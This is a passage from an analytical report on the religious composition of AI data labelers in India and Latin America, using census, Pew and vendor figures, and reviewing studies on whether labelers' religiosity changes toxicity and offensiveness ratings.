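Labelers are "statistically invisible" in India, according to the economics website Ideas for India, so most figures come from the industry. Its trade body, NASSCOM, estimated that about 70,000 people did this work in 2021. About 60% of the revenue came from the United States and only 10% from India, according to Mehrotra's *Human Touch*. Context reported in 2023 that about 50,000 labelers were freelancers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, while 20,000 worked full time for vendors. But vendors that employ and manage their own labelers took 65–70% of the revenue, according to Nasscom Community.

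The newest estimate, from the American company Scry AI, is at least 200,000 labelers, about half the world's total. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* places the 200,000 in rural towns and villages, while Imaz Press' *Dans les campagnes indiennes, les premières révolutions de l'IA* gives the same number for the whole country. Both credit the news agency AFP or carry its report, so they aren't independent. Scry AI and NASSCOM may have counted different people, so we can't tell how much the workforce has grown since 2021. NASSCOM forecasts up to one million full-time and part-time workers by 2030.

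Karya, a nonprofit that pays people to do small tasks on their phones, says it had signed up more than 200,000 workers by July 2026. It had paid them $4.42 million, an average of about $22 each, which is less than five hours' work at its minimum wage of $5 an hour. Most of these people can't be regular labelers, so adding them to the other estimates would make the workforce look much larger than it is.

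Much of the work reporters have described in India involves images, such as marking the joints of a hand or drawing boxes around motorcycles. But some labelers judge what chatbots write. The Week mentions workers who mark text as "helpful", "natural-sounding" or "robotic", and Karya says its workers and subject experts assess answers from Anthropic's model Claude in seven Indian languages. Religion could matter most among these workers, but no one has published how many there are.

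### Why the location of an office matters

Labeling companies go to small towns to save money. Muzammil Hussain, founder of the vendor Tika Data, told Context that clients pay little for simple work, so he cut costs by setting up in towns and villages. More than 80% of labelers come from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds, according to a NASSCOM report that Mehrotra cites.

An office in a big city can draw graduates from many states, but a village office mostly hires people who live within daily commuting distance. Many of them are women whose families would not let them move away or commute far. If most people in the area share a religion, most of the labelers probably do too, even if the vendor never asks about religion.

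Hiring by word of mouth can narrow the pool further. The Pew Research Center found in *Religion in India* (2021) that most Indians have close friends mainly from their own religious community. A labeler who tells her friends about a vacancy will therefore tend to recruit people of her own religion.

The table gives population shares by religion from the 2011 census for some of the places where vendors have hired. That census is still the latest with figures on religion, because India postponed the one due in 2021.

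| Place | Hindu | Muslim | Christian | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80% | 14% | 2% | 4% |
| West Bengal | 71% | 27% | 1% | 2% |
| Jharkhand | 68% | 15% | 4% | 13% |
| Kerala | 55% | 27% | 18% | under 1% |
| Palakkad district, Kerala | 67% | 29% | 4% | under 1% |
| Tamil Nadu | 88% | 6% | 6% | under 1% |

### iMerit in Metiabruz and Ranchi

iMerit, a California-based company with much of its staff in India, is the clearest case of a vendor hiring from a religious minority. One of its early offices was in Metiabruz, on the southern edge of Kolkata. Outlook Business' *Enabling technology* described the area in 2013 as predominantly Muslim and profiled Noorjahan Yusuf, a 24-year-old science graduate who had become an administrative supervisor there. Through a women's rights group working in her community, she had heard about a three-month course run by the Anudip Foundation,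 the charity that started iMerit. Recruiting through such a group would bring in local women.

Two later profiles are consistent with this. *Building a Path to Empowerment* (Wiker, 2018) describes young women working for iMerit in "a small Muslim community in eastern India". The Quint's *From Silicon Valley To Salt Lake* profiles Zartaj Nazneen, who went to an Urdu-language girls' school in Metiabruz and married before she graduated. Many Muslims in northern India and Kolkata speak Urdu, so her schooling is some evidence that she comes from a Muslim community, but it doesn't show how often she prays.

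None of these profiles gives the share of the office's workers who were Muslim, and iMerit's published statistics cover other traits. Its *Women in Tech* reports that 52% of its workforce are women and that 29% of these women are their families' only earners. The Michael & Susan Dell Foundation, which funded the company, puts the share of women at 56% and says that most employees come from low-income homes and have a high school education or less.

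A vendor that hires many women may still hire few Muslims. The Wire reported that only 16.3% of Muslim women in India were in work in 2020, the lowest share of any social group, so a vendor that recruited from women already in the job market would find relatively few of them. A vendor with an office in Metiabruz can recruit Muslim women who would not take a job across the city.

One such office could have little effect on the religious makeup of a company's whole workforce but a large effect on that of the people who label a particular dataset. When Mehrotra wrote, iMerit had about 5,500 employees in India, Bhutan and the United States. Suppose 300 of them worked in Metiabruz and 90% of those were Muslim, while the rest of the company was 14% Muslim, the same as India's population. The company as a whole would then be about 18% Muslim. If it assigned each item to three labelers chosen at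 random from all its staff, at least two of the three would be Muslim on about 9% of items. If it sent the whole project to Metiabruz, that figure would be 97%.

iMerit's workers in Ranchi, the capital of Jharkhand, come from a different mix of communities. Mehrotra met Chandmuni Kerketta, a 24-year-old from an Oraon family, one of the region's tribal peoples, who joined iMerit as a cleaner in 2018 and became a data operator within nine months. Imaz Press describes a 27-year-old Chandmani Kerketta, apparently the same woman, who now supervises a team of labelers from her village.

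Neither account gives her religion, and it can't be inferred from her Oraon background. Some Oraon people are Christian, some are Hindu and others follow Sarna, a traditional religion centered on sacred groves. Most of the 13% counted as "other" in Jharkhand's census figures wrote in Sarna or a similar faith, because the form had no box for them. A multiple-choice question about labelers' religion could easily miss these faiths too.

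These workers may have less influence on chatbots in the future. According to an October 2025 article on iMerit's website, AI training is shifting toward doctors, dentists, linguists and engineers. If those specialists judge chatbots' answers while the Ranchi and Metiabruz staff label images, the specialists' religions will matter more, and the specialists are less likely to come from one neighborhood.

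### Centers in Kerala and Tamil Nadu

Kerala has the largest Christian share in the table, but Infolks, the state's best-documented vendor, is in Mannarkad, a town in Palakkad district, where only 4% of the population is Christian. Its founder, Mujeeb Kolasseri, started with six workers in his family home and told Mehrotra that he wanted to bring work to the area. By the time she visited, Infolks had about 500 employees. A third were women and nearly 95% had just left college. If the employees matched the district's religious mix, about 335 would be Hindu, 145 Muslim and 20 Christian. With Kerala's mix, about 90 would be Christian.

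Mehrotra doesn't report her interviewees' religions. Names often reveal the religious community an Indian family comes from, but classifying the staff by name would count an atheist with a Muslim name as a Muslim. Even knowing every worker's religion would explain little about a chatbot's answers, because the main job at Infolks was labeling road scenes for Continental, a German maker of car parts.

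Christians in Tamil Nadu live mainly in the far south and on the coast. The labeling offices that reporters have described are inland, where the population is mostly Hindu. Mehrotra reports that almost all the workers at Tika Data's office in Hosur, near Bengaluru, are women. Some NextWealth staff work from home in villages in Namakkal district. One of them is a woman with a master's degree in mathematics who labels streetlights and animals for driverless cars.

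Objectways, another vendor, hires people in Karur and Chennai to film themselves doing chores or factory work. A 25-year-old in Chennai earned 250 rupees an hour for slicing mangoes with a phone strapped to her head, according to Khaleej Times' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026). None of these accounts gives workers' religions, so the statement that Tamil Nadu's labelers are mostly Hindu is inferred from the religious makeup of the state's population.

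### How Karya recruits

Karya shows how much a workforce's makeup depends on how people hear about the work. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, told Time that the app was open to anyone at first, and that the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Castes are hereditary groups ranked by Hindu tradition, but they also exist among Indian Muslims and Christians. Karya then had local charities give out access codes according to income and diversity requirements, because Chopra wanted to reach marginalized castes, women and religious minorities.

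The policy clearly changed the balance between men and women. Karya's average worker is now a woman in her early twenties who stayed at school until about 17 or 18. By contrast, fewer than a quarter of Indian workers on Mechanical Turk were women, according to a 2021 report cited by Context. Karya gives no breakdown by religion or caste, so we can't tell from its figures whether the policy worked as well for religious and caste groups as it did for women.

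Working from home also changes who applies. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered short data jobs to women outside the labor force in an experiment with 1,670 households in West Bengal. Only 15% took an office job, compared with 48% who took one they could do flexibly at home. Some of the women who would only work from home may come from stricter religious families. If so, home-based labeling would make the workforce more devout, but childcare and housework also keep secular women at home.

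### Belief, prayer and education

For *Religion in India*, Pew interviewed about 30,000 adults between November 2019 and March 2020. It found that 97% believed in God, 84% called religion very important in their lives and 60% prayed every day. In Pew's 2023–24 survey of Americans, 38% called religion very important.

Age and education make much less difference to how religious people are in India than in the United States. Large majorities of both younger and older Indians said religion was very important to them, and people with and without a college degree differed little. The main exception was Christians, among whom 59% of those with a degree called religion very important, compared with 78% of those without. An Indian vendor that hires graduates therefore won't necessarily get a less religious staff, unless many of the graduates are Christian.

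Region matters more than education. In the south, which includes Kerala and Tamil Nadu, 69% called religion very important, while 76% said it had been very important to their family when they were growing up. That drop was larger than in any other part of the country. If education has as little effect in the south as it does nationally, about two-thirds of the young graduates at Infolks would call religion very important. They would be less devout than other Indians but much more devout than Americans.

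The survey is more than six years old and left out anyone who was under 18 at the time. Karya's average worker was still at school then. Young Indians may have become less religious since, but even if 1% of them had no religion, and labeling selected for such people as strongly as Mechanical Turk does, only about 4% of labelers would have no religion.

### Teams whose religion was recorded

A few research projects have published the religion or caste of their Indian labelers. The most relevant is *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of how safe and culturally appropriate AI models' answers are. Its 12 Indian labelers worked in Tamil, Hindi and English, four in each language. The English group had two Muslims, one Hindu and one Catholic, who lived in Goa, Karnataka and Maharashtra. Four Indian adults chosen at random would include at most one Hindu only about 3% of the time, so the researchers probably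 wanted a diverse pool. The details came from vendors' staff lists, so at least one vendor knows some of its labelers' religions.

*Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024) used Karya's app to have women from poor rural families in Kannauj, a district of Uttar Pradesh, look for gender bias in Hindi sentences written by one of OpenAI's models. Of the women, 94% were Hindu and 93% belonged to a marginalized caste. About 19% of people in Uttar Pradesh are Muslim, so recruitment reached marginalized castes far better than Muslims. With three labelers per item, non-Hindus would be the majority on only about 1% of items.

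The religious makeup of smaller teams varies widely. Two Hindus and one Muslim decided which descriptions of social groups counted as stereotypes for *IndiBias* (2024). The researchers kept the number of votes for each item, so a lone Muslim vote stayed visible even when the majority disagreed. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which labels posts for aggression and bias, lists three North Indian Hindu men in their twenties among its English and Hindi annotators.

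The 16 labelers of *The Uli Dataset* (2023), which deals with online abuse of women and sexual minorities, were mostly activists. All identified as LGBTQIA+, and at least a third came from Muslim or Dalit backgrounds. Dalits are the people whom the caste system treated as untouchable. The labelers are weak evidence of whom a vendor would hire, because the researchers wanted people who had suffered online abuse or worked with those who had.

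Many projects screen labelers only by country. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used Prolific's country filter to recruit ten workers, who checked whether clues in test questions, such as a person's habits, would suggest a particular caste to Indian readers. The filter would have let through ten people from dominant castes or ten Dalits, although the two groups might disagree about which clues are insulting or even recognizable.

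### Whose religion

Knowing that most Indian labelers are religious is enough to assess the claim that labelers are secular, but to predict which answers they would prefer, we also need to know which religion they follow. Pew found that 72% of Hindus thought a person who eats beef can't be a Hindu, while 77% of Muslims thought a person who eats pork can't be a Muslim. Hindu and Muslim teams could be equally devout and still choose different answers about what to cook for guests.

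Caste can also divide people who share a religion. Karya's first hundred recruits were men from a dominant caste, while the women in Kannauj were mostly from lower castes. The two groups may have had almost the same share of Hindus, but they could easily disagree about whether a priest may turn someone away from a temple.

A mixed team might even favor secular answers because its members follow different religions. Suppose a grieving user doesn't mention a religion, and a model offers four suggestions: a Hindu rite, a Muslim prayer, a Catholic Mass and a walk with a friend. Each labeler might like the suggestion from her own religion best and the walk second. If the two Muslims, one Hindu and one Catholic from *Pluralis v0.1* voted that way, the walk would beat the Hindu and Catholic suggestions three to one head to head and tie with the Muslim one.

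In a team with the same religious mix as India as a whole, the Hindu reply would beat the secular one, which suggests a walk, by about four to one. In a team with Kerala's religious mix, it would win by only 55% to 45%, and the Muslim and Christian replies would lose heavily. These results depend on the assumption that labelers prefer a secular reply to one from another faith. Many Indians might not, since Pew found that large majorities of both Hindus and Muslims consider respect for other religions a very important part of their own. If the model also wrote a reply that mentioned God without naming a religion, that reply might beat the other four.

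## Latin American labelers and the decline of Catholic affiliation

Latin America is still mostly Christian, but many adults have left the Catholic Church in the past decade. National religious affiliation is therefore weaker evidence that labelers are religious here than in Kenya, the Philippines or India, and its strength varies a lot from country to country. If vendors attracted unaffiliated people as strongly as Mechanical Turk did in the United States, most labelers in Kenya, the Philippines and India would still have a religion, but about two-thirds of those in Chile would not.

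### Who has left the Church

*Catholicism Has Declined in Latin America Over the Past Decade* (Lesage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest regional figures, comparing two Pew surveys of the same six countries. For the second survey, interviewers spoke face to face with 6,234 adults between January and April 2024, according to Catholic World Report's *Catholics remain the largest religious group across Latin America, Pew says* (2026).

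| Country | Catholic, 2013–14 | Catholic, 2024 | Protestant, 2024 | Unaffiliated, 2013–14 | Unaffiliated, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 71% | 58% | 16% | 11% | 24% |
| Brazil | 61% | 46% | 29% | 8% | 15% |
| Chile | 64% | 46% | 19% | 16% | 33% |
| Colombia | 79% | 60% | 15% | 6% | 23% |
| Mexico | 81% | 67% | 9% | 7% | 20% |
| Peru | 76% | 67% | 18% | 4% | 12% |

The Protestant share barely changed in any of them. Latinobarómetro, a polling organization that covers most of the region, had already recorded a long decline in the share of Latin Americans who are Catholic, from about 80% in the mid-1990s to 59% in 2017.

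Figures for Uruguay and Venezuela are older. In Pew's 2013–14 survey, 37% of Uruguayan adults were unaffiliated, and Pew's estimate for 2020, which includes children, was 52%. In Venezuela, the 2013–14 survey found that 73% of adults were Catholic, 17% were Protestant and only 7% were unaffiliated. But Colombia and Mexico had almost the same unaffiliated share as Venezuela at the time, and it has since roughly tripled in Mexico and nearly quadrupled in Colombia. Venezuela's share would now be about 13% if it had grown at Brazil's slower rate, or about 27% if it had grown at Colombia's.

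People who leave the Catholic Church don't always leave religion. In Brazil, 13% of adults grew up Catholic and are now Protestant, while 7% grew up Catholic and are now unaffiliated. In Colombia, the corresponding shares are 8% and 13%. Latin American Protestants also tend to practise more than Catholics do. In Argentina, 63% of Protestants attend services every week, compared with 12% of Catholics. A Brazilian labeler who left Catholicism for a Pentecostal church may well be more devout than her Catholic parents.

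### Unaffiliated people who believe and pray

Most unaffiliated Latin Americans believe in God. Lesage and colleagues found that 92% of the unaffiliated do in Brazil, about three-quarters in Mexico and 62% in Argentina. Religion News Service (2026) reports that 46% of unaffiliated Brazilians and 47% of unaffiliated Colombians pray every day. Both rates are higher than the rate among Christians in any European country Pew surveyed, the highest being 44% in Italy.

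A developer that asked labelers only which religion they belong to could easily misread the answers. It would count a Brazilian who prays every night but belongs to no church as secular, and a Swedish Christian who doesn't believe in God as religious. Only 58% of Sweden's Christians say they believe in God.

Countries with similar levels of affiliation can also differ in religiosity. The unaffiliated share is 23% in Colombia and 24% in Argentina, but 57% of Colombians call religion very important, compared with 37% of Argentines. The gap in daily prayer is even wider, with 71% of Colombians praying daily, according to the website Fully Catholic, compared with 39% of Argentines. A vendor with offices in Bogotá and Buenos Aires could have the same share of unaffiliated workers in both, even if its Colombian workers were much more religious.

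### What surveys of labelers asked

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, compared 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. They posted a questionnaire of more than 100 questions as a paid task on Microworkers, an American platform, first in Spanish in the winter of 2020–21 and then in Portuguese in January 2023. In 2022 they ran the Spanish version again on another platform, Clickworker, to check whether the pandemic had distorted the results. They also interviewed 15 Argentines, 22 Venezuelans and 15 Brazilians.

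| Workers surveyed | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Main income comes from this work | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |

The Venezuelan workers were mostly young men, and many had degrees in technical subjects such as engineering or computing. Inflation had destroyed the value of local wages, so even badly paid tasks were attractive if they paid in dollars. Competition was fierce, and workers who could write code to speed up a task had an advantage. Women with children or parents to look after had less time to compete.

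In Brazil, where the economy was more stable, better-off people had little reason to do this work. It appealed more to people who were short of money and needed to earn from home. Nearly two-thirds of the women in the Brazilian sample had children in their care.

*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contrast and also covers Madagascar and France. It uses the same 477 Brazilian questionnaires and 283 from Venezuela, collected on the same two platforms, so it doesn't independently confirm the contrast.

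Neither study reports anything about religion. Tubaro and colleagues list their questionnaire's topics as basic demographics, family, education, employment, income, internet use and the work itself.

The difference in sex ratio between Venezuelan and Brazilian labelers probably has little effect on affiliation. Lesage and colleagues found that men and women in the six countries were, in general, equally likely to be Catholic, Protestant or unaffiliated. The difference could matter more for religiosity, because women pray more than men in many Christian countries.

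Venezuelans may supply a larger share of the region's labels than of its labelers, because half of the Venezuelans studied did more than 20 tasks a month, while four in five of the Brazilians did fewer than ten. But Microworkers also offers jobs other than labeling, such as liking social media posts, and neither study shows how many of the tasks involved judging a chatbot's answers.

*Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller, 73-question survey of 100 workers in 16 countries who used the platform Toloka. Half were women, 68% were between 18 and 35, and 31% had a bachelor's degree. Venezuelans made up 36% of the sample and Brazilians 24%. Labeling was the main kind of work for 35%, while others mostly tested software, filled in surveys or translated.

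Williams and colleagues modeled their demographic questions on Latin American censuses and asked how many rooms people's homes had and what the walls were made of. Mexico's census, which they cite as a model, has a question on religion, but their published results include nothing about religion.

Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, focuses on women who label data. She surveyed 30 labelers in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025, and asked participants to pass the survey on to others. The survey results cover gender, jobs, pay and working conditions, but not religion. Mushro reports that 68.8% of respondents were women. That figure isn't possible with 30 answers but fits 11 out of 16, so many respondents may have skipped the question. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a vendor.

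Her respondents are still relevant because they named Remotasks, Outlier and Appen among their platforms, and these vendors are closer to chatbot training than Microworkers is. She also reports that clients strongly prefer European Spanish, and that voice recordings from Spain can earn more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America. If clients have the same preference for written work, some of the people who judge a chatbot's Spanish are in Spain rather than Latin America, and Latin American religion has less influence on the chatbot's answers than the number of labelers in the region suggests.

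### Young and educated labelers

Nobody has published data on these labelers' religions, so an estimate has to start from people of similar age and education. Young adults are the age group most likely to be religiously unaffiliated in all six countries. In five of the six, people who finished secondary school are more likely to be unaffiliated than people who didn't.

For Argentina, the effect of age is easy to calculate. The unaffiliated share is 32% among adults aged 18–34, 21% among those aged 35–49 and 18% among older people. Applying these shares to the ages of Tubaro and colleagues' Argentine workers, with a small mismatch because their middle group runs to 54, gives

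$$0.71\times 32\%+0.27\times 21\%+0.02\times 18\%\approx 29\%$$

That is five points above the national figure of 24%. The same calculation for Brazil gives 19%, four points above the national figure. Age alone gives a selection odds ratio of about 1.3 in both countries, far below the 4.2 on Mechanical Turk.

Argentines who finished secondary school are also more likely to be unaffiliated (28%) than those who didn't (18%). If all the Argentine workers had finished secondary school, the estimated unaffiliated share would rise from 29% to about 33%. The true increase is probably smaller, because young Argentines have more schooling than older ones, so the adjustments for age and education partly overlap.

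If platforms selected workers only by age and schooling, about two-thirds of Argentine labelers would still have a religion. But platforms may also attract less religious people for other reasons, as Mechanical Turk seems to have done. The table shows what would happen if selection were as strong as it seems to have been on Mechanical Turk, and how strong it would have to be for half of a country's labelers to be unaffiliated.

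| Country | Unaffiliated, all adults | Unaffiliated, aged 18–34 | Unaffiliated labelers if the ratio is 4.2 | Ratio needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 33% | 44% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Argentina | 24% | 32% | 57% | 3.2 |
| Colombia | 23% | 33% | 56% | 3.3 |
| Mexico | 20% | 30% | 51% | 4.0 |
| Brazil | 15% | 21% | 43% | 5.7 |
| Peru | 12% | 18% | 36% | 7.3 |

For half of the labelers to have no religion, the ratio would have to be above 60 in Kenya but only 2.0 in Chile, which is slightly less than the ratio among the Americans whom Boas and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements. A mostly unaffiliated workforce is therefore quite plausible in Chile, possible in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and less plausible in Brazil or Peru.

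Even then, most of the labelers might believe in God. With a ratio of 4.2, about 43 of every 100 Brazilian labelers would be unaffiliated. If they were typical of unaffiliated Brazilians, only three or four of the 43 would not believe in God. On the same assumptions, about 57 of every 100 Argentine labelers would be unaffiliated, and 22 of those would not believe. The number of nonbelievers could be higher in both countries, because platforms may attract atheists more strongly than they attract believers without a church, and Mechanical Turk had many atheists and agnostics.

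Hiring for education may also leave out some of the most observant Christians. In Argentina, Chile and Peru, people with more schooling are less likely to be Protestant, while the Catholic share doesn't differ by education. In Chile, 75% of Protestants call religion very important, compared with 48% of Catholics. A vendor that hired only Chilean graduates could have the usual share of Catholics but a smaller share of Protestants, so its Christian workers could be less devout on average than Chilean Christians overall.

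### Where the gap with the United States disappears

The answer depends on which Americans we use for comparison. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 29% of all American adults and 43% of those aged 18–24 were religiously unaffiliated. Young adults in Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Mexico are therefore at least as likely to have no religion as the average American adult. If "less religious than the public" means the American public, young labelers in those four countries could fit the description, at least by affiliation, even if they are no less religious than other people their age there.

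Young Chileans are the only young Latin Americans about as likely as young Americans to be religiously unaffiliated. The unaffiliated share is 11 points lower among young Argentines than among young Americans, although the gap between all Argentines and all Americans is only five points. Young people in both countries have moved away from religion, but more young Americans have done so. The age groups don't match exactly, because Pew's youngest Latin American group runs to 34. Most of the Americans also answered online or on paper, while the Latin Americans answered an interviewer and may have been less willing to say they had no religion, so the real gap could be smaller than it looks.

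Religiosity shows a different pattern, with Argentina and Chile close to the United States and Brazil far above it. Among Americans, 38% call religion very important and 44% pray every day, compared with 37% and 39% in Argentina. In Chile, 40% call religion very important. In Brazil, 79% call religion very important and 76% pray daily.

The choice of measure matters most in Colombia. A third of young Colombians are unaffiliated, a larger share than among the American public. But if young Colombians prayed as often as other Colombians with the same affiliation status, about 68% would pray daily, three points below the figure for all Colombian adults. That estimate is likely too high, because young Colombians probably pray less than older people in the same church, but it would have to fall by about 40 points to match the 27% of Americans aged 18–24 who pray daily.

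Brazil also matters more than Chile for the claim that labelers are secular, because it seems to supply more labelers. Brazilians and Venezuelans together made up 60 of the 100 workers in Williams and colleagues' sample. The sample was too small, and its recruitment too dependent on one platform, to give reliable national shares, but it gives some reason not to treat the least religious countries as typical of the region's labelers.

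### Where Venezuelan labelers live

Venezuela has supplied more labelers than its population would suggest. Tubaro and colleagues cite research in which nearly 75% of some platforms' workers were Venezuelan. Venezuela also has the most outdated religious figures, with estimates of 13% and 27% for the unaffiliated share of its population. If selection into labeling were strong enough to give an odds ratio of 4.2, about 39% or 61% of Venezuelan labelers would be unaffiliated, depending on the estimate, so we can't tell whether most of them would have a religion.

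Migration adds to the uncertainty. Millions of Venezuelans have left since the mid-2010s, many for Colombia and Peru. Williams and colleagues explain that emigrants often lack the certificates they need for ordinary jobs in their new country, while online work doesn't require them. Mushro believes this migration accounts for the high number of responses she received from neighboring countries, but she doesn't report how many respondents were born in Venezuela. Everyone in Williams and colleagues' sample, including the 36 Venezuelans, lived in their country of origin. Emigrants may use other platforms, or fewer of them may do this work than Mushro thinks.

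A country's national figures on religious affiliation can be misleading for its immigrants. A Venezuelan who moved to Santiago at 28 probably brought her religion with her. If a vendor has 100 labelers in Chile, the national figure implies that 33 are unaffiliated. But if half of the labelers are Venezuelan, and 13% of Venezuelans are unaffiliated, the expected number falls to 23.

Tubaro and colleagues found that some workers in Venezuela use software that hides their location so that they can pose as residents of neighboring countries and get better-paid tasks. Colombia's figures on Catholic affiliation would therefore be the wrong ones to use for a labeler who claims to be in Bogotá but lives in Caracas.

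## Whether religious belief changes the labels people give

Devout workers can push a model toward religion only if they label differently from secular workers. Most of the research on this concerns toxicity ratings. In the largest American study, people who called religion very important flagged more comments as toxic than people who called it unimportant. But ratings varied far more between individuals than between these two groups, and a labeler who is strict about insults doesn't necessarily prefer chatbot answers that mention God.

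### Hindu and Muslim labelers in Bangladesh

*Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (Rifat, Safir and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to this question. The researchers held a focus group with six people who had labeled South Asian YouTube content for violence connected with religion, and also observed and questioned them as they worked. The researchers concluded that everyone involved, from choosing the data to labeling it, overlooked religious sensitivities because they were trying to be objective and "scientific", and that the material lost its context as a result.

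Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed, who co-wrote the paper, gives more detail in an essay for The Immanent Frame. He doesn't name the paper, but he also describes six labelers working on religious conflict in South Asia, so he very probably means the same project. The three Hindus and three Muslims he watched were all native Bangla speakers, and they rated posts from Bangladesh and West Bengal.

Ahmed's main example is the post about the hijab and peace, which counted as mild under the rules because it contained no explicit threat. The labeler saw a threat in it because she knew that such sentences had come before bloodshed, but Ahmed implies that she gave it the low score anyway.

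In this example, the labeler disagrees with the rules, not with another labeler. Ahmed doesn't compare the Hindus' scores with the Muslims' or say how the Hindus read the post. If they also saw a threat, her reading probably came from knowing the region's politics rather than her faith. A Bangladeshi atheist might have recognized the threat just as quickly. To separate belief from background, researchers would have to compare devout and secular labelers who grew up in the same place.

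### The argument that the categories are secular

Ahmed calls the rules secular because they treat religion only as a trait that people can be attacked for, like race. In the communities he studies, religion is also how people tell right from wrong, and the rules don't account for that. He thinks the rules, which developers consider neutral, reflect a Western, secular worldview. He believes labelers who keep giving the expected answers eventually start to think in the system's categories.

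*Discipline and Label* (2024) similarly argues that Western social categories in general pass from the instructions to the workers and then into the data.

Ahmed anticipates the objection that any set of categories loses something, and replies that religion is a special case because, for these communities, it underlies every other judgment. But the hijab post is stronger evidence that the rules were too literal than that they were too secular, because a better secular rule could also have caught it. A person can write or apply the question "Does this post call for a ban on a religious practice?" without believing in God.

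His argument still matters for interpreting the larger studies, which mostly asked people for their own opinions. Labelers who follow a client's rules have less freedom, and screening them for agreement with the developer, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may further reduce the differences between them. Belief may therefore affect labels less in paid labeling than it did in these studies.

### Religious Americans flag more comments

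For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". The researchers deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about. Among the workers, 31% said religion was very important to them and 32% said it was not important.

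They counted a comment as flagged if the worker rated it at least moderately toxic. They then estimated how much each trait changed the odds of flagging a comment, holding the worker's other recorded traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds of flagging a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Religion not too important | Religion not important | 1.22 times |
| Religion somewhat important | Religion not important | 1.57 times |
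| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 times (not significant) |

Religion had one of the strongest associations of any trait, and the odds rose steadily with how important religion was to the worker. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed once the researchers accounted for religion and the other traits, so the religious workers weren't simply expressing conservative politics.

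A difference can sound larger when expressed in odds than in percentages. If workers to whom religion is not important flag 30% of comments, odds 1.84 times as high mean that the most religious workers flag about 44%. The whole Mechanical Turk sample would then flag about 37%. A workforce as religious as India's population, where 84% call religion very important, would flag about 43%, assuming that the rest call it somewhat important. Replacing the American workers with this workforce would therefore add only about six percentage points, if belief had the same effect in India as in the United States.

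The religious workers were also more likely to say that a toxic comment contained profanity or a threat. A filter trained on their labels would probably be stricter about swearing, but that wouldn't make a chatbot encourage religious practice.

Belief may not explain the whole association. Some people tend to give strong answers to every question, so they could rate religion as very important and a comment as very toxic without one causing the other. Kumar and colleagues removed workers who failed their attention checks, but such checks can't detect everyone who answers this way.

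### Moral values in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the participants first read a definition of extremely offensive language, while the others relied on their own idea of it.

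Participants completed a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. The study did not record their religion. Purity is the closest of the six to religion because it includes avoiding spiritual contamination, but people can care about it without believing in God.

The researchers sorted participants into six groups, each made up of people with similar moral values. The group that agreed most strongly with all six values came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The group that agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the region around China. Religiosity seems to vary across these regions in much the same way.

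But members of the group with the strongest moral values agreed with each other only 1.05 times as much as with outsiders, which was not a statistically significant difference. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africans and 1.31 for North Americans, so living in the same region predicted agreement better than sharing this moral outlook. Another of the moral groups had the highest ratio of all, 1.46, so values did have some bearing on agreement. Even within regions, though, agreement was low, at 0.09–0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

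Two comments about religion show that a region's religiosity is a poor predictor of whether its participants find a comment offensive. In one, the commenter asked whether growing American support for things such as adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Participants from the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions generally found it offensive, while those from sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. In the other, the commenter mocked Donald Trump's supporters for defending a Christian whom the commenter called a child predator. Participants from sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America found it offensive, while those from the Arab region, North America and Western Europe did not.

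These two comments were among those that divided the regions most, and a region's label for a comment could depend on as few as three people. So they are weak evidence about what Africans or Arabs think, but a good reason not to assume that religious countries give similar labels.

### Whether the effects survive reanalysis

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed four datasets of English comments, including the two described above. The analysis gave each labeler and each comment a separate baseline, so that 20 ratings from one strict Baptist wouldn't be treated as ratings from 20 different Baptists. It also pulled small or uncertain effects toward zero. An effect "survived" only if zero was outside the range that had a 90% probability, under the model, of containing the true effect.

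In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the labelers had a detectable effect on its own in the reanalysis. One of these was POPQUORN, which Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected from Americans on Prolific. Their paper, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found that Black participants and people over 60 gave higher offensiveness ratings. These effects disappeared in the reanalysis, possibly because it gave each of the 262 labelers a separate baseline. POPQUORN has no information about religion, so this result can't show whether religion affects the ratings.

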